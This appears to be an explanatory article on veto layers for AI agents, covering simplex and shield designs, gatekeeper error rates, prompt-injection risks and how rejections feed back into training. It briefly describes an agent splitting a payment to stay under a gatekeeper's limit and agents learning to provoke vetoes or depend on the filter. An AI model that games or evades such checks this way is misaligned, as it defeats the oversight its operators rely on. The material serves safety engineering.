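# Veto layers for AI agents: blocking proposed actions before execution and learning from the rejections

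## What a veto layer is and how it is built

A veto layer is a separate check that every action proposed by an AI agent must pass before it takes effect. The agent may be a program that steers a robot, or a language model that uses software tools to send emails, edit files and move money. The module or person that does the checking is called the gatekeeper. Designers add a veto layer when they cannot establish in advance that the agent will always act safely, as is usual with neural networks, and when some mistakes are too harmful for the agent to learn by making them. The idea is older than current AI. Control engineers have built such checks into aircraft, cars and robots under names such as "safety filter" and "run time assurance", and computer scientists who derive the check from a formal model of the environment call it a "shield".

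### One cycle, step by step

In a simple example, a small rover carries parcels to a mark on a warehouse floor, 30 centimetres short of a wall. Twice a second it reads its sensors and chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. The terms for describing this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. The rover's *state* is its speed and its distance from the wall. Its *action* is the acceleration it chooses. After each step it receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. It gets 10 for reaching the mark and minus 1 for every half-second spent on the way. Its *policy* is the rule, often probabilistic, for choosing an action in each state.

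Learning also requires some estimate of the future. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of the *action value*, or Q-value, as the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the rover is 3.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second. Accelerating would bring it to the mark in three steps, and coasting in four. Without discounting, accelerating is therefore worth 10 − 3 = 7 and coasting 10 − 4 = 6. The rover proposes to accelerate because its reward does not take the wall into account.

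The gatekeeper then checks whether the proposed action would leave the rover enough room to stop. A vehicle with speed v and maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, and Phan and colleagues use this formula to decide when a rover can still avoid an obstacle. If the maximum acceleration and braking are both 1 metre per second squared, half a second of full acceleration would leave the rover moving at 2.5 metres per second with 2.375 metres left, but it would need 3.125 metres to stop. The gatekeeper therefore rejects the proposed action and sends the motors a substitute, such as full braking, which becomes the executed action. The rover then observes its new speed and position, and the cycle begins again.

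The check has to look past the next instant, because half a second of acceleration would not by itself have caused a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the states that currently break no rule from the smaller set in which the vehicle can keep obeying the rule indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is outside the smaller set because, although it has not hit anything, it can no longer stop in time. A gatekeeper that tested only for contact would approve every action until a collision was unavoidable.

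Language-model agents go through the same cycle. The state is the conversation and the condition of any files or accounts the agent can reach, and the action is usually a tool call, which is a structured request to run a piece of software. *Agentao* (2026) describes a loop in which the surrounding program extracts each call from the model's output, discards malformed ones, checks the permission policy, records the decision, and adds a message to the model's context if the policy denies the call.

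### The simplex architecture

The rover with its emergency brake is a small example of the simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. Crenshaw (2008) traces the architecture to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and says its purpose is to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

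Sha illustrates the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The example has a slow sorting program that has been proven correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter them. When it finishes, a quick pass checks whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and it is usually produced quickly.

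Controlling a machine is harder, since there is often no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha proposes checking only whether the simple controller could recover from the state the command would produce. The system rejects any command that might lead to an unrecoverable state and allows the rest. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose complex flight software should keep the aircraft within the limits of a secondary controller based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747.

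The complex controller may also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A ground-collision avoidance system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Simplex designs rely on verifying the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so engineers can replace or retrain the complex part without repeating the verification. This is also the usual answer to the question of who checks the checker, since people can check a small one themselves. The design requires extra hardware and software, each piece of which can fail or be attacked, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller could do the job alone.

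### What can happen to an unsafe action

Full braking is a *replacement*, meaning that the gatekeeper discards the proposed action and substitutes a fallback that need not resemble it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) identifies two versions in the literature. One uses a fixed failsafe manoeuvre, and the other picks at random from the actions verified as safe. Only the failsafe is feasible when the situation is too complex to compute the full set of safe actions in time.

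In *projection*, the gatekeeper replaces the proposed action with the closest safe one, keeping as much of the agent's intention as safety allows. For the rover, this is the largest acceleration that still leaves room to stop, about 0.42 metres per second squared instead of the proposed 1. The rover speeds up a little and the ride stays smooth. But projection requires a measure of distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that there may be none when actions come as a list of separate options. The nearest safe alternative to deleting a database, for example, is much less clear than the nearest safe acceleration.

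*Masking* checks actions before the agent chooses one. Suppose the rover's policy gives accelerating a probability of 0.6, coasting 0.3 and braking 0.1. If accelerating is unsafe, the mask removes it and rescales the rest, so that coasting gets 0.75 and braking 0.25. The agent therefore never proposes an unsafe action. However, the gatekeeper must identify a good part of the safe set at every step, whereas replacement only requires it to check one action and have one fallback. If it can verify only one or two actions, the agent has too few choices to learn properly. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a related system for language models, which constrains text generation so that the model produces only tool calls that comply with the rules.

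The gatekeeper can also *return* the action so the agent can try again. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into one, a human overseer sends no action to the environment, so the agent stays where it was and chooses again. *Soteria* (2026) holds language-model agents to a verified plan, and a model that tries to skip a required check gets back an error listing the actions available at that point. Returning an action works well when the environment doesn't change between attempts. The rover keeps rolling while it chooses another action, so it needs a fallback even if its actions can be returned.

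Finally, the gatekeeper can *escalate* to a person. Agentao's rules can allow an action, deny it, or prompt the user. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) defends a similar division into execute, ask and refuse. It argues that gatekeepers with only two outcomes can only escalate the cases they cannot resolve, although unclear requests and plainly harmful ones call for different treatment.

### Kinds of gatekeeper

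The rover's check was easy because one formula covered the danger. In other systems, the designer has to choose how to judge proposed actions, and the options differ as much in the information they need as in what they cost to run.

Written *rules* take the fewest resources to run. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a company's policy into two types of rule: one blocks a tool call while a condition holds, and the other blocks it until a condition holds. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python functions that check a call's arguments and the state of the database. Such rules work only if their facts are reliable and someone foresaw the case. NOMOS accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages, so if an attacker's text persuades the agent to claim that the user approved a transfer, the claim does not affect the verdict.

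A *verified model* can cover situations that nobody listed individually, but only if it includes everything in the environment that is relevant to safety. Krasowski and colleagues say the method does not apply without such a model. For one well-known type of shield, the work done in advance also grows exponentially with the number of states, which is manageable when the environment is a small grid but impractical when it is an office computer.

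*Learned classifiers* use labelled examples instead of a model, and their verdicts are only as good as those examples' match to the agent's actual work. Llama Guard, Meta's widely used family of classifiers, sorts text by harm category. *AgentTrust* (2026) objects that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to erase a whole disk will depend on the surrounding words, when the important fact is that the command can't be undone. A general *language model* acting as judge can weigh context and apply a policy written in ordinary prose, but it is slow and must be given that context.

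*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time gatekeepers for robot agents added to each harmless task. A purely rule-based gatekeeper added almost none, and fine-tuned classifiers added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. Designs that relied on a large language model for key steps added 7.59 to 22.81 seconds, even when the underlying scheme was a set of rules. That delay might be acceptable for a household robot, but it is too long for the rover, which has half a second between decisions.

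*Humans* bring knowledge that no one has written down, but using them as gatekeepers takes by far the most time and effort. Abel and colleagues used programs in place of a human in their experiments because a real overseer would have had a huge amount of work and slowed training unacceptably. Attention is also scarce when deployed coding agents ask their users to approve commands.

### Misses and false blocks

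A gatekeeper's *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions it rejects. The number of blocked actions is not enough to calculate either rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), an account of a production system, stresses that estimating them requires examples whose correct verdict is already known, or a sample that somebody has judged independently.

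The rover shows why lowering the rate of missed dangers can raise the rate of unnecessary blocks. After coasting for half a second, it would be 2.5 metres from the wall and need 2 metres to stop, so the gatekeeper approves. On a wet floor, the brakes might manage only 0.7 metres per second squared, and the rover would need 2.86 metres to stop. If the designer builds that lower braking figure into the check, the gatekeeper will catch the danger on wet days but also block safe coasting on dry ones. Provably safe methods are conservative by design. In the framework of Krasowski and colleagues, the check may reject a safe action but never approves an unsafe one, as long as the model is right.

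Learned gatekeepers involve the same trade-off. They score each action and block those above a threshold, but the scores of harmful and harmless actions overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined gatekeepers that score how far outside text has influenced a tool call. With the threshold set to flag no harmless calls in the test, a version built on the Llama model missed 75 percent of the unauthorized actions and one built on Gemma missed 62.5 percent. The sample was small, at 48 unauthorized actions, but the trade-off is general, and both error rates can fall together only if the gatekeeper has a better source of information.

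A gatekeeper's error rates also depend on the cases it is tested on. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested a version of Llama Guard on two collections of violations. On a curated set, it missed 15 percent of violations and wrongly blocked 9 percent of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, it missed 46 percent of violations with nearly the same false-block rate.

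When rogue behaviour is rare, even an accurate detector can also end up intervening mostly against agents that are doing nothing wrong. *StepShield* (2026) compared detectors and found that a language-model judge caught 95.4 percent of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of the others, while a set of fixed patterns caught 86 percent and wrongly flagged 78 percent. In that test 8.1 percent of cases were rogue, a share the paper treats as realistic, so about 60 percent of the judge's alarms were correct, against 9 percent for the patterns. If only 1 percent of cases were rogue, about 15 percent of the judge's alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

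Whether false alarms or missed dangers matter more depends on the setting. Elevator designers accept false alarms because a door that reopens for no reason is a small annoyance, while one that closes on a passenger can injure them. The requirements for Auto GCAS reversed this priority, ranking doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, after which it could not prevent any collisions.

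### Penalties and trained refusal

The two common alternatives to a veto change what the agent tends to propose but don't block any proposed action. The simpler one is a penalty in the reward. The designer might subtract 100 points whenever the rover hits the wall, and after some collisions the rover would learn to slow down. Krasowski and colleagues class this as a soft constraint, under which the agent can still try any action, is likely to be unsafe early in training, and ends with a safer policy but no guarantee of safety. Penalties don't require a model of the environment, which makes them a reasonable choice where mistakes do little harm. They can also be combined with a veto. A veto penalty is a negative reward for proposing an action that the gatekeeper then blocks, so the rover can learn about the wall without hitting it.

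For language models, the alternative to a veto layer is training the model to refuse harmful requests. AgentTrust presents its external checker as a complement to such training that catches mistakes the trained model still makes, without retraining it. Such mistakes can be expected because, according to Agentao, text planted in a web page or a tool's description can lead a model to propose actions its user never wanted. Unlike a trained refusal, a rule outside the model doesn't depend on the network that has just read the planted text. But a second language model acting as judge may well read that text too.

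Because the veto layer is separate from the policy, blocking an action does not by itself change the policy that proposed it. The rover that brakes at the wall today may propose to accelerate there again tomorrow. An agent that behaves safely only while the veto layer is present has *filter dependence*. Whether an agent develops it depends largely on what, if anything, the agent learns from each rejection.

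## Ways of passing a rejection back to the agent

After a veto, the environment receives a different action from the one the agent proposed, and the reward and next state come from the action that ran. Reinforcement-learning algorithms improve a policy from stored records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state, so the designer has to choose which action to record and whether the reward should reflect the rejection. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) ask what reward the action that never ran should receive.

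### Four records of one veto

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording a veto. A *naive* record pairs the proposed action with the reward the executed action earned. A *penalty* record does the same but subtracts a veto penalty from the reward. An *executed-action* record omits the proposed action and stores the executed action with its reward. A *combined* record has two entries, one for the proposed action with the penalty and one for the executed action without it.

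Suppose the warehouse rover comes to a lane used by forklifts. Its action values are 6 for "cut across" and 4 for "stop", so it proposes to cut across. The gatekeeper makes it stop instead. The reward for that step is 0, and the rover estimates that the state it is now in is worth 8. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves the old value of the recorded action part of the way towards a target:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × value of next state − old value)

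With a discount of 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and a learning rate of 0.5 moves the value halfway to it. Under the naive record, the value of "cut across" rises from 6 to 6.6. A veto penalty of 5 lowers the target to 2.2, so the value falls from 6 to 4.1 instead.

| Record | "Cut across" | "Stop" | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the veto | 6 | 4 | cut across |
| Naive | 6.6 | 4 | cut across |
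| Penalty of 5 | 4.1 | 4 | cut across |
| Executed action | 6 | 5.6 | cut across |
| Combined | 4.1 | 5.6 | stop |

Only the combined record changes the rover's choice after one veto. The penalty record nearly does, and it would succeed after a second veto, which would lower the value of "cut across" to 3.15. The executed-action record would also succeed after a second veto, when "stop" reaches 6.4, but only because stopping turned out to be worth more than 6. If the next state had been worth 6 instead of 8, "stop" could never have risen above 5.4. The rover would have kept proposing to cut across, since nothing in its records would have lowered that action's value of 6.

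The naive record makes the rejected action look better than before. This is accurate for the guarded system, where proposing to cut across ends in a safe stop. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that, with this record, unsafe proposals may be part of the agent's best policy, and they insist that the shield stay on after training. They also require this for an agent trained with punishments, because punishment does not guarantee that the final policy will be free of unsafe actions.

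They also suggest having the agent submit a ranked list of actions so that it can learn more from each veto. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action. If the rover ranks "cut across", "reverse" and "stop" in that order and the shield rejects the first two, the rover can update its values for all three at once.

The naive and penalty records are both flawed because they pair the action "cut across" with a next state that came from stopping. Phan and colleagues avoid this with a simulation. While the fallback controller is in charge, a model predicts the state the agent's own action would have led to one step later, and the training program stores that prediction with the penalty. The agent learns something about the consequences of its proposed action without carrying it out. This requires a model that predicts dangerous states well, although a gatekeeper that checks actions by simulating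 them already has one.

### Why the learning algorithm matters

The worked example used Q-learning, an *off-policy* algorithm, which means it can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose. The update to "stop" is therefore valid whether the rover or the gatekeeper decided to stop. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) note in *Safety Filtering While Training* that an off-policy algorithm can treat the safety filter as an expert and store the filter's action in place of the agent's.

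*On-policy* algorithms, of which proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best known, assume that the current policy chose every action in the data. They raise the probability of an action when its results were better than expected and lower it when they were worse, and they rely on each action appearing as often as the policy would choose it. Suppose the rover's policy proposes to cut across 90 percent of the time and to stop 10 percent of the time, and the gatekeeper replaces every proposal with a stop. Under the executed-action record, the data contains only "stop" actions, so "stop" gets ten times the weight it should.

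*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes the record that PPO learns from, which includes the action, the reward and the probability that the policy gave to the stored action. PPO divides by this probability when it compares the new policy with the old one. This causes trouble when the stored action is a fallback that the policy would almost never have chosen, because its probability is close to zero.

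For on-policy learning, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore store the proposed action, so the algorithm trains as if the filter were part of the environment. Adding a penalty causes no conflict because it changes the reward, not the action. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty record wherever possible and the executed-action record only for off-policy algorithms. In their experiments, the effect of storing the executed action also depended on how far the gatekeeper moved it. Storing it helped with projection and hurt with replacement, they suggest because the policy was less likely to have chosen a replacement itself.

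### Constant and proportional penalties

The simplest veto penalty is a constant, whose size means little unless it is compared with the other rewards. Hamilton and colleagues subtracted 1 for each intervention in a pendulum task where a step could earn up to 5, and 0.001 in a spacecraft task where docking earned 1. A spacecraft agent that triggered a veto on every one of the 1,000 steps allowed would have lost only as much as one docking earned.

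A constant ignores how wrong the proposal was. The alternative is a penalty that grows with the correction, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use the formula

r − α‖proposed − executed‖²

where r is the ordinary reward, α sets the weight of the penalty, and the double bars measure the distance between the two actions. In the earlier wall example, the rover proposed an acceleration of 1 when the largest safe value was about 0.42. If the gatekeeper projects the action to 0.42 and α is 1, the penalty is 0.58², or about 0.34. Had the rover proposed 0.52, the penalty would have been 0.01. The agent can improve by degrees, whereas a constant penalty gives it no credit for getting closer to the limit until it is actually inside. On the other hand, squaring makes very small excesses almost free, so there is little pressure to remove the last of them.

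The penalty also depends on the fallback. If the gatekeeper replaces the same proposal with full braking, at −1, the distance is 2 and the penalty is 4, about twelve times as much. So a proportional penalty suits projection, where the size of the correction reflects how unsafe the action was. Tool calls lack a natural measure of distance, so a designer could instead give each rule its own fixed penalty, with a higher one for breaches that cannot be undone.

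### Ending the episode

The gatekeeper can also stop the attempt. Phan and colleagues compared two training methods. One stored only the fallback's action as training data and continued the attempt. The other penalised the rejected proposal, used safe actions to bring the system to a halt, and left those safe actions out of the training data. On their pendulum task, policies trained only on replacements still produced unrecoverable actions in every test run, while those trained with the penalty produced none. The methods differ in the penalty, the stored action and whether the attempt ends, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

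Ending an episode is itself a penalty when the agent expected further reward. If the forklift veto ended the rover's run, there would be no next state to count, so the target for "cut across" would drop from 7.2 to 0 before any explicit penalty. Adding the penalty of 5 would lower the action's value from 6 to 0.5 in a single update.

But the effect reverses if finishing the task would bring a larger penalty than the veto. Suppose the rover is penalized for time, and the mark is so far away that the remaining steps would carry a total penalty of 12. If a veto carries a penalty of 5 and ends the run, the rover learns to seek it out. Hamilton and colleagues guarded against a related problem in their pendulum task, where breaking the safety rule ended the episode. They added 5 to the reward at each step to make most rewards positive, because with mostly negative rewards the agent might have learned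 to end the episode as quickly as possible.

### A separate cost with a budget

Constrained learning keeps safety out of the reward. Each veto adds 1 to a separate cost, the designer sets a budget d for the average cost per episode, and the algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most reward without exceeding it. A common method combines the two in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

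Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ, which rises when the agent is over its veto budget and falls, though never below zero, when it is under. If the budget is 2 vetoes per episode, the agent averages 6, and each adjustment is half the excess, λ rises by 2. The agent receives the same penalty λ for every veto between adjustments, and λ keeps changing until the number of vetoes is roughly within budget.

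This spares the designer from guessing the penalty, but someone still has to choose the budget. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) argues that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and that typical budgets allow violations unacceptably often. This objection is weaker when a reliable gatekeeper is in place, because the budget then counts attempts that were blocked before they could do harm. But an agent within its budget has no reason to reduce its unsafe proposals any further, and those that remain will be dangerous if the gatekeeper later misses one.

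### Penalties that are too small, too large or clipped

In the forklift example, a veto penalty below 1.2 would not have lowered the value of "cut across". The target without a penalty was 7.2 and the old value was 6. A penalty of 1 would have reduced the target to 6.2, which would still have raised the value to 6.1, and the rover would have proposed the same action again.

In the long run, a small penalty can still be enough. If the rover can propose "stop" itself, it gets the same outcome as a veto without the penalty, and it will learn this with enough exploration. A small penalty may not be enough when the gatekeeper can do something the agent cannot. Suppose a skilled human takes the controls after each veto and leaves the rover in a state worth 8, while the rover can reach at most 6 alone. The penalty then has to exceed 1.2, or the rover does better by provoking a veto.

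When designers penalise actual harm and not vetoes, the sufficient amount depends on the environment. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a simple case in which every step costs 1, an unsafe end is one step away and the goal is two. If the charge for the unsafe end is only 1, the best policy goes there every time, because that is the quickest way to stop paying. The charge must exceed 2. For tasks that end in either a goal or an unsafe state, they derive a general threshold for the reward at the unsafe state:

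(lowest ordinary reward − highest ordinary reward) × D/C

or the lowest ordinary reward, if that is lower still. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish, counting only policies that are certain to finish. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 when outcomes are fully predictable and approaches 0 as they become random. In the simple case the formula gives (−1 − 0) × 2/1 = −2, and halving C would double the required penalty.

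Rarity and delay push the figure up as well. *The Oversight Game* weighs a penalty for violations against the cost of asking for oversight, and its threshold is inversely proportional to the smallest chance of a violation under any unsafe policy. *The Oversight Game* (2025) thus implies that guarding against a one-in-a-thousand violation takes ten times the penalty that a one-in-a-hundred violation does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers unsafe states that the agent can never leave, with a charge of C at every later step. If an unsafe action can take up to H steps to lead to such a state, then with discount factor γ it is enough that

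C > (highest reward − lowest reward)/γ^H − highest reward

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, C must exceed about 1.9 when the harm is 10 steps away and about 7.2 when it is 20 steps away. A veto penalty avoids this problem because the agent receives it as soon as it proposes the action.

A very large penalty for failure can make the best policy safe but harder for the agent to find. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy safe, and that raising it further doesn't harm optimality. Nangue Tasse and colleagues warn, however, that excessive penalties slow learning. An agent that loses heavily in its first attempts may also stop exploring before it discovers any reward. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) report on a strategy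 game where gathering a resource earned 1 point. Agents that lost 1 point for each invalid action ended up gathering nothing, even on the smallest map.

The theorem also assumes that the penalty applies only to real failures, but a veto penalty also applies to harmless actions blocked by mistake. Suppose a harmless action is worth 1 point more than the next best option and the gatekeeper wrongly rejects it 5 percent of the time. With a penalty of 5, these mistakes reduce the agent's reward by an average of 0.25 points per attempt, and the action remains worthwhile. With a penalty of 30, the average reduction is 1.5 points, and the agent gives up the action.

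Clipping rewards can undo a well-chosen penalty without anyone noticing. Some training programs limit every reward to a fixed range, often −1 to 1, to keep the updates stable. In the forklift example, this would shrink the penalty from 5 to 1, and the value of "cut across" would rise to 6.1 instead of falling to 4.1. Clipping can also make large and small penalties equal. Phan and colleagues trained a rover with a penalty of 20,000 for an unrecoverable action, a reward of 10,000 for reaching the target, and a penalty of at least 5 for any other step. Clipped to that range, an unrecoverable action would receive the same penalty as an ordinary step. A designer who needs clipping should scale the rewards first or track safety separately from the reward.

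### Masking and silence

Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so there is no rejection to report. Huang and Ontañón illustrate the effect on learning with a policy network that scores four actions, A to D, and converts the scores into probabilities. Each action starts with a score of 1 and so a probability of 0.25. If the agent picks A and earns a reward of 1, an update with a learning rate of 1 raises A's score by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each. If a mask excludes C, the remaining actions each have a probability of one third, and the update raises A's score by 0.67, lowers B's and D's by 0.33 each, and leaves C's unchanged.

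The agent has learned nothing about C. C now has a higher score than the allowed actions B and D, and without the mask the agent would choose C 23 percent of the time, and B and D 16 percent of the time each. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) likewise points out that poor choices are punished more than invalid ones, because a permitted action loses probability when it turns out badly, while a forbidden action receives no correction. In a large network C's score may still drift, because the same parameters are used for many states, but the drift doesn't depend on whether C is safe.

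A variant samples from the masked probabilities but calculates the update from the unmasked ones. C's score would then fall by 0.25 after A's success, but it would rise if A had earned −1, so this variant doesn't reliably teach the agent about C either.

Q-learning's target also needs to change. It uses the best action value in the next state, and Krasowski and colleagues restrict that search to safe actions. Suppose the best safe action there is worth 8 and a forbidden one has an untested estimate of 12. Without the restriction, the target would be 10.8 instead of 7.2, and the rover would head for that state because of an action the mask always blocks.

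### Written reasons

A gatekeeper can explain a rejection to a language-model agent in words. Suppose the agent proposes to pay £900 to a new supplier without an invoice, and the gatekeeper refuses. If the agent received only a penalty of 5, it would need more attempts to find out whether the problem was the amount, the supplier or the missing invoice. If the gatekeeper instead replies that payments above £500 need a manager's approval, the agent can ask the manager.

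The rejection message usually goes into the model's context without changing its parameters, so the correction lasts only while the text remains there. The same model may propose the same payment in its next conversation. To make the correction permanent, a developer has to train the model on it, for instance by storing the rejected call, the reason and the corrected call as an example. A precise reason also reveals the limit, and an agent trying to complete its task could split the payment into two of £450 to stay under it. Gatekeepers that give detailed reasons therefore need rules that cover such workarounds.

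### Vetoes as training labels for the gatekeeper

A veto can also train the gatekeeper instead of the agent. Each decision by a human overseer gives a classifier a training example, made up of the state, the proposed action and the verdict. Once the classifier predicts the verdicts well enough, it can take over from the overseer, as in experiments with a human-trained "Blocker". The agent may learn nothing from the rejections, but its unsafe proposals are useful as examples of what to block.

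Rejections are usually rare, so the data for training a classifier is unbalanced. If an overseer blocks 20 of 1,000 proposals, a classifier that approves everything is right 98 percent of the time but catches none of the actions it should block. Developers therefore give blocked cases extra weight or collect more of them, and they judge the classifier by its miss rate and false-block rate. Using the same vetoes to penalise the agent makes the shortage worse, because the agent learns to stop proposing actions that get blocked. It may also switch to kinds of action that the overseer never judged.

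The labels also include the overseer's mistakes, and later experience corrects only some of them. If the gatekeeper approves a harmful action, someone may notice the damage, but a harmless action that it blocks never runs, so nobody finds out that it would have been fine. A gatekeeper that learns only from visible errors will therefore tend to become stricter over time, unless people regularly review a sample of what it has blocked.

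## What can be proved about blocking and about learning from it

Proofs about blocking apply to the agent and the gatekeeper as a combined system, and they can hold for any agent, even one that always proposes the worst available action. Proofs about learning apply to the policy the agent learns, and their conclusions can change when the designer switches algorithms or stores a different action in the training data.

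### The shield guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The model must cover everything the environment might do, but it can leave out the probabilities. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

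The method treats safety as a game. In each turn the environment picks any event the model allows, and the controller then picks an action. An algorithm finds the *winning region*, which contains every state from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every state that could follow lies in this region. For the tank, it blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is too low, it opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since closing it earlier could let three seconds of outflow empty the tank.

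Krasowski and colleagues give the argument in a general form that does not depend on games or tanks. An action counts as verified if every state it could lead to is safe and offers at least one verified action in turn. The proof is then a short induction:

1. The system starts in a safe state that offers a verified action.
2. Suppose the system is in such a state after some number of steps. The gatekeeper executes only verified actions, whether they are the agent's own or replacements. By the definition of "verified", the next state is also safe and also offers a verified action.
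3. The system is therefore safe after every step.

The definition refers to itself, so a practical gatekeeper needs a way to end the recursion. It can compute in advance a set of states that the system never has to leave, or it can simulate a planned sequence of actions and check that it ends in a safe state, such as the warehouse rover standing still.

The induction does not depend on the agent's policy, so the guarantee covers the agent's first random attempts as well as its trained behaviour. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks no more than it has to. For every action it forbids, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which allowing the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. A shield built from a vague model may still block many actions, because such a model is consistent with many environments.

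### What the proof takes for granted

The shield's guarantee holds only if its model of the environment is right. If the tank's inlet could deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102, even though the shield had worked exactly as specified. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game by counting any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the shield guarantees nothing once the environment departs from the model.

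The safety rule also has to be right. The tank's rule covers the water level but not the temperature, so the shield would let a controller turn off the heater. Designers sometimes weaken the rule deliberately. Krasowski and colleagues describe "legal safety", used for self-driving cars and robots, which does not count unavoidable violations that somebody else causes, so a car that is provably safe in this sense can still be in a crash.

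Finally, the system needs a safe fallback in every state it can reach, and doing nothing is often unsafe. Leaving the tank's valve alone will empty the tank if the valve is closed and people keep drawing water, or flood the room if it is open and nobody draws any. A gatekeeper that could only reject commands would fail in both cases. Tool calls are often easier to block safely, because an unsent payment usually does little harm, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

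Without a model, a shield can be built from experience, but its guarantee is much weaker. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a shield that records each catastrophic state-action pair in a table when it first occurs and blocks it from then on. Agents that share the table never repeat one another's mistakes. This works only if the exact same state can recur, the table stays small enough to store, and somebody can tell which action was the mistake.

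Identifying the mistake can be hard. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states in which both available actions lead one step closer to disaster, so the mistake was entering the chain. A table that recorded only the final step before each disaster would need two disasters to forbid both actions in the last state, and the agent would still have no way out.

### What the filter costs, and what happens without it

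*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that blocking actions during training need not leave the agent with a worse policy, although engineers often assume it does. The proof assumes a *perfect* safety filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe. Training with such a filter is safe throughout. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of the kind studied also converges with the filter in place, and the best policy it can find earns as much as the best safe policy.

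The result follows from treating the filter as part of the environment. Proposing an unsafe action then becomes another way of choosing its safe replacement, so the agent loses no safe options and gains nothing by proposing unsafe ones. But the result describes the policy that learning eventually reaches, not how long learning takes. It also requires the least restrictive filter possible. Most real filters block some safe actions, and a policy that needs those actions will do worse.

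The guarantee holds only if the same filter stays in place after training. The agent has no incentive to propose the safe action itself, so the theorem allows it to depend entirely on the filter. This dependence causes no harm until someone removes the filter.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove something about what happens after removal. When their gatekeeper intervenes, a backup policy takes over and brings the system to safety. The agent's training data instead shows the attempt ending with a reward of −1. If training comes within ε of the best possible score on this altered task, then without the gatekeeper

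chance of failure ≤ backup policy's chance of failure + ε

Both chances give less weight to later failures. There is also a limit on how much reward the agent gives up compared with any other policy, such as the best safe one:

lost reward ≤ 2p/(1 − γ) + ε

Here p is the chance that the gatekeeper would have interrupted that other policy, and γ is the discount factor. With rewards of up to 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is at most 100. If the gatekeeper would interrupt the best safe policy in 1 percent of runs, the loss is at most 2 points plus ε.

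The weakness is that ε appears in both formulas. An ε of 1 means training fell 1 point short of a possible 100, which would normally count as excellent, but it also adds 1 to the bound on the probability of failure, which makes that bound worthless. To guarantee a failure rate within 2 percentage points of the backup's, training would have to come within 0.02 points of the best score, which can rarely be confirmed for a neural network.

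### A guardrail for an uncertain world

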